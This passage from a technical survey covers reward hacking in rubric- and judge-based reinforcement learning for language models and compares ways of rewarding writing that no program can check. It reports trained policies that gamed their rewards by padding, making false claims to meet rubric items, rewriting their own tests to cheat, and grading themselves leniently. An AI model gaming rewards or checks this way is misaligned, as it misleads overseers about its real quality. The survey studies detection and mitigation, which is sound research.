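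Quality still fell less with a better training judge. In medicine, GPT-5.4's ratings of overall quality fell by 2.26 points when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge and by 0.95 when gpt-oss-120b was. In science, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

### Planting a bias to time the start of hacking

It is hard to tell when reward hacking begins in an ordinary run, because nobody knows the answers' true quality and the judge has many biases at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, address this by giving the judge a bias they chose. Their environment, CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), adds 0.5 to an answer's rubric score whenever a second judge detects a chosen feature. If the feature is self-praise, a boastful answer with a rubric score of 0.4 gets a reward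 of 0.9, more than a plain answer with a rubric score of 0.8. The policy trains on the total, but the researchers record the rubric score and the bonus separately.

They date the onset of hacking to the first step at which the average bonus per answer and the feature's frequency among the highest-scoring answers have both passed set thresholds. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they try 12 pairs of thresholds and use the step that comes up most often.

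They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset, with one of four biases at a time. Hacking occurred in six of the eight runs:

| Rewarded feature | Dataset | Odds ratio before hacking | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
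| A fixed format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio for the first 60 steps is above 1 if the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones, and below 1 if it was less common. Within each dataset, a lower ratio went with a later onset. A plausible explanation is that when a feature accompanies good answers, training on the real task also makes the feature more common, so the policy receives the bonus more often.

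Six runs are too few to establish this, and how often the feature appears at the start probably matters too. Wang and colleagues suspect that the other two runs showed no hacking because the rewarded features were too rare. That would fit the previous section's finding that a policy first exploits the trick that earns a reward most often.

Hacking spread quickly once it began, except with the fixed format. When asked directly for each feature, the untrained model produced the fixed format in 66% of attempts and the other features in at least 95%. Tricks that are harder to perform therefore seem to spread more slowly.

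The biases also hurt performance on benchmarks. RL without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. The score rose only to 44.4 with a bonus for particular words and to 43.2 with a bonus for blessing phrases. With a bonus for self-praise, it fell to 36.1.

Because the onset is known, CHERRL can also test methods of detecting it. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late answers in the training logs without access to the separate bonus. Its estimate was within 16 steps of the reference onset in five runs and 82 steps late in the sixth. A simpler monitor that examined each step on its own missed the onset in three of the six runs. Real biases may be harder to detect, since each of these runs had a single planted bias with a large bonus.

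### Dropping criteria at random

If a policy hacks a rubric because the same items reward it at every step, changing the items might help. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of each rubric's items at every training step, always keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. The judge grades all attempts at the same prompt on the same items, because otherwise two equally good attempts could get different scores.

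They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose API prices are 20 times as high, as the gold judge. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score in medicine peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter results on medical and science benchmarks:

| Gold score | Medicine, best | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
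|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout barely changed the best score, but quality fell less afterwards. In science, it still fell by 16.4 points with half the items dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Using every item and stopping at the peak would have produced a much better science model than using dropout and continuing to train. Dropout is therefore most useful when the developer can't tell when to stop.

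The mathematics may explain why the method slows hacking without preventing it. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropping a fraction $f$ of the items multiplies the average advantage by $1-f$ and leaves its direction unchanged, so a trick that satisfies one item still earns reward whenever that item remains. But dropping items also adds noise, which is greatest for an attempt whose advantage depends on a single heavily weighted item and smaller for one that is better on many items. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as an established mechanism.

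Rubrics often state the same requirement in several items, which weakens the effect of dropping items at random. If two items both reward clear organization and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time. *Block Dropout* groups items with similar wording and drops them together, so the requirement disappears 50% of the time. It gave higher gold scores than ordinary dropout in both subjects and at all three model sizes.

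In medicine, dropping 60% of the rubric items gave a slightly lower score late in training than dropping none, probably because the remaining items no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good. POW3R, an alternative that gives more weight to the items on which attempts at the same prompt differ most, also did worse than the unchanged rubric (27.0% against 28.2%). Each condition had only one run, so these small differences are uncertain. The larger gains in science are more convincing, especially since dropout also helped smaller models there.

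Dropout can't add a missing item. If no item penalizes false claims, a random selection of the items won't either.

### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks a rubric for missing and vague items before RL begins. One model tries to write an answer that earns full marks despite a serious defect. A judge grades the answer against the rubric, and another model checks that the defect is real and serious. If the attack succeeds, a repair model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid items are intact. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

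In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks until the repair adds a check on the location. The method can also expose judge errors, because an attack counts as successful whenever the judge awards full marks, even if the judge misapplied a rubric item.

The researchers tested whether the rubrics gave the better of two existing answers a higher score. Averaged over nine test sets, RubricArmor was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answers. The rubrics stayed about the same length, so the improvement came from better items rather than more of them.

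This test has the weakness described in the previous section: judges with similar accuracy on existing answers had very different effects in RL. The researchers therefore also trained three small policies with the rubrics. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, though often by a small margin. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the best competing method had a slightly higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 (40.0% against 39.6%), but RubricArmor led after a correction for answer length (33.6% against 31.9%). This suggests its policy relied less on padding.

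That is only indirect evidence of less reward hacking. GPT-4.1 graded the trained policies, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini had graded items in the rubric comparison, so the two graders may share weaknesses. A more direct test would track the training reward and an independent gold score throughout the run. The attacks also cover only the defects that the attacking model identifies, and RL may find others.

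### Revising the rubric during training

A developer can also add items during training to catch failures that did not exist when the original rubric was written. Mahmoud and colleagues cite work that derives new criteria during training from comparisons between pairs of answers. Adding items addresses incompleteness more directly than dropout does. Like refreshing a reward model with new labels, it helps only if whoever writes the new items doesn't share the judge's weaknesses.

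Mahmoud and colleagues suggest revising rubrics online and adding targeted negative items, but they tested neither. A negative item would also need enough weight to offset the credit that a passage containing a false claim can earn. Suppose the bicarbonate rubric gains an item of weight −1 for false claims, which brings the total weight to 18. A long passage that makes a false claim but earns the explanation item would gain 4/18 and lose 1/18, so including it would still raise the score.

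### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Developers who can't afford a gold judge may be able to get a stopping signal from the policy itself. The *self-internalization gap* of Mahmoud and colleagues measures how differently the policy writes when it can and can't see the rubric. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then compute the average log-probability per token that the same policy gives those answers without the rubric, and subtract the average with it:

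$$\Delta = \overline{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)} - \overline{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, \text{rubric})}$$

If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.4. A gap nearer zero means the policy has become more likely to write such answers without seeing the rubric. These answers are a good target by the rubric's standard. In medicine, the panel scored the base model 0.75 when the model could see the rubric, while the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini never scored above 0.38 without seeing it.

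Within each of the four main runs, the gap and the panel's score had a correlation of at least 0.91 and peaked within 100 steps of each other. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising almost to the end, so it was no use for deciding when to stop. In the medical runs at three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score on a 100-point scale, while stopping at the training reward's peak lost 0.45 to 1.81 points. The gap was an accurate signal of when to stop, but using it saved less than two points because the panel's score fell only slightly after its peak.

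The gap doesn't measure what the rubric leaves out. In both runs with gpt-oss-120b, it kept moving toward zero until the end, so a developer relying on it would have kept training. But by the end of the runs, judges without the rubric preferred the base model.

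## Training options when no answer can be checked

Policies trained against judges have learned to pad their answers, invent usage policies and satisfy rubric items with false claims. But a developer who wants a model to write well often has no verifier to use instead. Suppose a user asks for a condolence letter to a colleague, Ana, whose father has died. The user met him once, when he talked about teaching Ana to sail. The letter should mention this, offer to cover her shifts next week and stay under 120 words. One draft does all of this in plain language. A second does it in smoother prose, but invents a long evening with the father.

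A program can count the words and search for "sail", and both drafts pass. It can't tell which letter would comfort Ana.

### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

Comparisons of verifiers and judges usually change both the source of the prompts and the source of the reward, because the verifier scores mathematics and the judge scores conversation. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied the two separately. Every run trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on 5,000 prompts. The judge was an 8-billion-parameter reward model that scored whole answers without a reference.

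| Training | MATH500 | AIME 2024–2026 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| RL on mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 |
| RL on mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 |
| RL on chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 |
| SFT on mathematics | 65.8 | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| SFT on chat | 46.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

All scores are percentages. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge, here Qwen2-72B-Instruct, prefers the model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's, with a correction for length.

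Only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. Yet RL on the full set of chat prompts with a reward model raised the MATH500 score about as much as RL on mathematics prompts with a verifier, and produced a chat score twice as high. The choice of reward mattered most when answers could differ in more than their final result. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval when training on mathematics prompts, and 12.7 points (from 35.1 to 47.8) when training on questions from many subjects.

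These results show that a judge can be a useful reward, at least in a short run, and that training with a verifier can leave much of a model's conversational ability undeveloped. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may already reflect some of what makes an answer correct.

The mathematics gains may also have needed little teaching. After four rounds of sampling, or about 4,000 attempts, the chat run had already reached 77.2 on MATH500. Shao, Li and colleagues had found that even random rewards could raise an earlier Qwen model's score on that benchmark, but Yin and colleagues report no run with random rewards. Memorized test problems can't be the whole explanation, since single-attempt accuracy also rose on the 2026 AIME, which took place after the model's release. But with 32 attempts per problem on that exam, the base model solved 36.7% and the chat-trained model 26.7%,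 a difference of three problems. RL may mostly have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

The rise from 4.3 to 29.9 on AlpacaEval after training on mathematics probably has a similar cause. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 25.6% for the base model to 3.2% after RL with the verifier, so the model had largely learned to finish its answers. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already hold a conversation, RL with the verifier raised the AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while RL with the reward model on chat prompts raised it to 35.1.

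### How far the comparison goes

Each run had only 60 rounds of 1,024 attempts, compared with up to 1,200 steps in the experiments where Liu and colleagues saw gold scores rise and then fall. The chat run's AlpacaEval score rose from 45.1 after 40 rounds to 61.2 after 60, when training stopped, so the experiment doesn't show whether or when the score would have peaked with more training.

Chat quality is subjective, and only models judged it. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked the runs in the same order but found a much smaller gap than the first judge did, scoring the chat run 21.9 and the mathematics run 8.9. Both judges may also favor the same kinds of responses as the reward model.

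The SFT rows are weak evidence against SFT. The demonstrations came from public data sets, and the model made three passes through 5,000 of them, while each RL run scored about 61,000 fresh attempts. SFT on mathematics still got the highest AIME score in the table. It scored 10.1% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test where guessing would get about 25%, so the model may often have failed to give an answer the grader could read.

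For the letter to Ana, a reward model would favor whatever its raters tended to prefer, probably warmth, fluency and a clear structure. Its score might reflect the fact that the request mentions no long evening with the father, but nothing in its training ensures this. If raters liked specific memories and had no reason to doubt them, the reward model would favor the second draft.

### Rewarding reasoning that makes a reference answer likely

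If the developer has a good letter for each request, the policy can learn from it without copying it token by token or having a judge compare it with the policy's own letter. In *Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the policy writes some reasoning, and the training program then computes the probability that the same policy gives each token of the reference answer. Reasoning that makes the reference answer more likely gets a higher reward. The method needs questions and answers but no worked reasoning.

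The token probabilities have to be combined into one number. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole reference, which is far too small to be useful when the text is long. For a letter of 150 tokens, each with probability 0.5, the product is about $10^{-45}$. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) therefore considers log-probabilities generally more practical for long references.

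An average avoids tiny numbers but can reward the wrong thing. Suppose a reference has only four tokens, three of them easy to predict and the fourth "sail":

| Reasoning | Easy tokens | "sail" | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 each | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| "Mention the sailing story" | 0.8 each | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.24 |

The plan makes the crucial word, "sail", 20 times as likely, but the arithmetic mean falls because the three easy tokens together lose more probability than "sail" gains. The geometric mean rises because one very unlikely token lowers it sharply, and the plan makes that token more likely. The weighted mean gives each token a weight of $-\log p$, where $p$ is its probability without reasoning, so "sail" counts 44 times as much as an easy token. Wang and colleagues subtract the score without reasoning and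 set negative results to zero, so the plan would get no reward under the arithmetic mean.

One part of the update reinforces the useful reasoning, as in GRPO, and the other trains the policy to produce the reference answer after that reasoning. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that when the reward is a log-probability, the second part resembles ordinary SFT.

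Wang and colleagues trained three base models on 200,000 question-and-answer pairs. For Llama-3.1-8B, the nine benchmark scores they list average 43.3% after SFT and 54.5% after training with the weighted mean, though they report slightly higher overall figures of 46.0% and 56.2%. With the arithmetic mean, the policy's reasoning soon became short and repetitive, as the example would suggest, while the other formulas kept it long and varied.

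Most of the improvement came from tasks where reasoning helps to find a definite answer. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 29.0% to 76.0%, but instruction following rose only from 58.3% to 59.0%. Some of the gain may come simply from reasoning before answering, which the SFT data did not teach. Although the method is meant for data without a verifier, most of these benchmarks have answers that a program can check, and none tests open-ended writing such as letters.

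With a letter as the reference, the reward would favor plans that lead toward that letter, such as keeping the tone plain and offering practical help. A plan for a different but equally kind letter would earn little reward. The training program scores only the policy's reasoning against the reference, not the letter the policy would write. If the policy plans well but then makes up an evening with Ana's father in its letter, the reward won't penalize the invention.

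### Mixing verifier and judge rewards

Many tasks are partly checkable, so a developer may want both kinds of reward. Yin and colleagues tried several ways of combining mathematics and chat prompts:

| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed prompts, reward model for both | 78.6 | 54.0 |
| Mixed prompts, verifier for mathematics and reward model for chat | 81.0 | 46.5 |
| Mathematics with the verifier, then chat with the reward model | 83.2 | 48.8 |
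| Chat with the reward model, then mathematics with the verifier | 80.4 | 52.2 |

For the second row, the reward model's scores were divided by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's scale. The verifier scored 2.4 points higher on MATH500 than the first row, but this difference is hard to distinguish from chance, because a repeat of the first run with another random seed scored 80.6. The verifier's disadvantage on AlpacaEval is clearer, because the two seeds differed by only 1.5 points there. The runs in the last two rows had twice as much training as the others, so their higher MATH500 scores don't show that training in stages is better.

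In those runs, each attempt got only one kind of reward. The letter to Ana needs both kinds, because a program can check its word limit but not its tone. VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), a method from Damani and colleagues, multiplies a verifier's 1 or 0 by the output of a *discriminator*, a second model that estimates the probability that a person wrote the attempt. Training updates the discriminator along with the policy, using human examples and the policy's latest attempts.

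Multiplying the scores means a program must pass the tests to get any reward. Suppose one program passes by cheating, and the discriminator gives it a 1% chance of being a genuine demonstration. Another program is a genuine attempt that fails the tests, and the discriminator gives it 60%. Adding the two scores would give the first program 1.01 and the second 0.60. Multiplying gives them 0.01 and 0, so the cheating program gets almost no reward.

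If the discriminator is as accurate as possible, the probability it gives to a feature $z$ is

$$D(z) = \frac{\rho(z)}{\rho(z) + \pi(z)}$$

where $\rho(z)$ is how often the feature occurs in human text and $\pi(z)$ is how often it occurs in the policy's. In the paper's story-writing experiment, ordinary RL gave more than half of the stories an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. At 50%, the discriminator would give an ominous story 0.1 / 0.6 = 0.17 and any other story 0.9 / 1.4 = 0.64. This pushes the policy back toward the human proportions, and the preference disappears once it reaches them. A fixed judge with a taste for ominous stories would keep pushing toward more of them.

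### Likeness to human writing

The story experiment is the closest of these to writing a letter. Damani and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on highly rated human stories, then trained it with RL. No program can check a story's quality, so the "verifier" was a judge that compared each story with a human one. A different judge, GPT-5.5, measured the results. VARL raised the model's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Ordinary RL won slightly more often, but its stories were less varied and less like human ones, and about 30% of them were overwritten.

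VARL also worked when the verifier could be cheated. In an arithmetic task where the policy could rewrite its own tests, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, and the policy cheated in about 1% of attempts. Under ordinary RL, it cheated in more than 96%, even with a KL penalty. Cheating began to spread under VARL around step 30, then fell back. The researchers suspect that the discriminator had by then learned to treat cheating as a sign that an attempt came from the policy. VARL worked even though 10% of the demonstrations, which came from another model, contained cheating. But a discriminator offers little protection against a trick that is as common in the demonstrations as in the policy's attempts.

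The method is sensitive to what the discriminator reads. When the discriminator read whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the policy's stories swung between longer and shorter as the two models adapted to each other. Training was steadier when a language model first reduced each story to a description of its plot, style and tone. The researchers report that keeping training stable took work and that some instability remained.

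For the condolence letter, a program could enforce the word limit, and a discriminator trained on real letters would discourage stock phrases that the policy overuses. But the discriminator might also reward the invented evening, because real condolence letters often describe time the writer spent with the person who died. To catch the fabrication, the discriminator would have to compare the letter with the user's request, and it would not learn to do that from human letters collected without the facts behind them.

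### A policy that checks its own work

A developer without a strong judge could have the policy score its own attempts. Dash and colleagues tested this with checklists, which resemble rubrics with equal weights. A language model turned each prompt into yes-or-no questions, and the policy answered them about its own attempts. For the letter, these might be:

1. Is it under 120 words?
2. Does it mention sailing?
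3. Does it offer to cover Ana's shifts?
4. Does it avoid claims that the user didn't supply?
5. Does it sound sincere?

The policy answers each question several times, and an item passes if enough of the answers are yes. An attempt that passes every item gets a reward of 1. Any other attempt gets the share of items it passed, multiplied by a constant. With a constant of 0.5, for example, passing four of five items gives 0.4. This partial credit is the "soft" part of the method's name, Soft-SVeRL.

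Because the same weights write and grade the answers, training can raise the reward by making the policy a more lenient grader. This apparently happened in the simplest version, where the policy's score on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. Dash and colleagues call this failure "always-yes collapse".

The method added three safeguards. The policy was also trained as a grader on examples with known labels. It also trained on its own recent attempts when its repeated answers mostly agreed, counting an item as met if at least 75% of the answers were yes and unmet if at most 37.5% were. A penalty discouraged yes answers for attempts that had failed at least one item.

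With all three and eight answers per item, IFEval rose to 77.0%. Outside judges did much better:

| Source of the checklist verdicts | Training steps | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| No RL | 0 | 73.9% |
| Frozen copy of the starting policy | 200 | 73.8% |
| The policy itself, with safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 200 | 82.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 200 | 84.0% |

The self-checking run had half as many steps as the runs with outside judges, so part of the gap may be due to shorter training. It was also much shorter than the 400 steps in which the unprotected policy collapsed, so it doesn't show that the safeguards would hold for that long. The comparison with the frozen copy is still encouraging. The policy learned nothing from a grader fixed at the policy's own initial quality, so improving the grader during training probably mattered.

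The safeguards depend on the labeled examples. A program can label the first item on the letter's checklist, and a careful reader can label the next three. Labels for sincerity would be opinions. Without reliable labels, the policy could learn to call every letter it writes sincere. IFEval doesn't test this problem because all its requirements have definite answers.

### Grading proofs, then grading the grades

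A mathematical proof in ordinary language is also hard to check automatically, but experts can usually agree on whether an objection to it is valid. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used this agreement to train a language model as a judge that has to justify its scores. They collected 17,503 competition problems, and mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatally flawed. The judge wrote a list of faults followed by a score $s'$, and received a reward of $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s$ was the expert score.

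This reward doesn't depend on whether the grader's criticisms are correct. If a proof deserves 0.5 because its third step skips a case, a grader that gives it 0.5 for an imaginary error in the seventh step still gets full reward. The researchers therefore used expert ratings of the first grader's criticisms to train a second grader to check whether the faults were real and justified the score. They multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's rating. The average rating of the first grader's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but these ratings also came from the second grader, and the first had been trained to raise them. The first grader's scores for proofs stayed as accurate as before.

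The proof-writing policy then had to grade its own work. Each attempt contained a proof and a self-assessment, and its reward was

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

where $s$ is now the grader's score for the proof, $s'$ is the policy's own score for it, and $m$ is the rating of the self-assessment. If $m$ is 1, a correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1. A worthless proof gets 0.24 if the policy admits that it is worthless and 0 if the policy calls it perfect. This means that a group of eight failed proofs can still produce a learning signal. GRPO will reinforce the honest assessments even though no proof succeeded.

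As the policy improved, its errors became harder to find. The researchers had the grader analyze each new proof many times and used the second grader to confirm any faults it found. If one analysis catches an error 20% of the time and the analyses are independent, at least one of 16 will catch it 97% of the time. Repeating the analysis doesn't help if the grader always accepts a particular gap. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced expert labels entirely, and in spot checks they agreed well with expert judgment.

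Human experts graded the final competition proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. These results are much stronger evidence than the paper's results on its own 91 problems, which the trained grader scored. But the competition proofs came from a large search, with 64 starting proofs per problem, 64 analyses of each and up to 16 rounds of revision, so the results don't show how much the second grader contributed.

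Of these methods, this one would be the most likely to catch the invented evening in the letter to Ana. The first grader could object that the user never described it, and the second could confirm this by rereading the request. Rereading couldn't confirm an objection such as "too formal for a close colleague", because thoughtful people could disagree about it and nothing in the text settles the matter. A second grader trained on one group's opinions would enforce that group's taste more consistently without showing that it was right.

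### Supervised fine-tuning on good demonstrations

The developer could also collect good condolence letters and apply ordinary SFT. The model would have no score to exploit, and it can learn tone, length and restraint from the letters without anyone having to define them. The result depends heavily on who wrote the examples. In Dash and colleagues' experiments, SFT on answers by gpt-oss-120b raised the IFEval score from 73.9% to 81.9%. RL reached 84.2% after 500 steps with the smaller gpt-oss-20b as the judge. This SFT result is far better than those of Yin and colleagues, although the starting models and tests were different.

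The same SFT hurt the model's performance elsewhere, lowering its MATH500 score from 87.6% to 83.6%, while RL raised it to 89.6%. This fits the earlier evidence that SFT on outside text tends to cause more forgetting than RL.

Fine-tuning on good human examples may not be enough for longer writing. When Damani and colleagues fine-tuned their model on popular human stories, it won fewer comparisons than before. Its stories looked human on the surface but lost coherence and fell into repetitive loops. They attribute this to compounding errors. SFT might work better for a 120-word letter, which leaves less room for errors to build up, but none of these experiments tested short personal writing.

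Real letters also contain details the model can't know. If someone wrote "I still remember the evening your father cooked for us", and the training prompt says only "Write a condolence letter to a colleague", SFT raises the probability of a memory with no basis in the prompt. A model trained on many such pairs could learn to make up memories. The developer can reduce this risk by adding the writer's facts to each prompt or removing unsupported details from the letters. They would also need examples where the user supplies no memories and the letter offers only sympathy and help.
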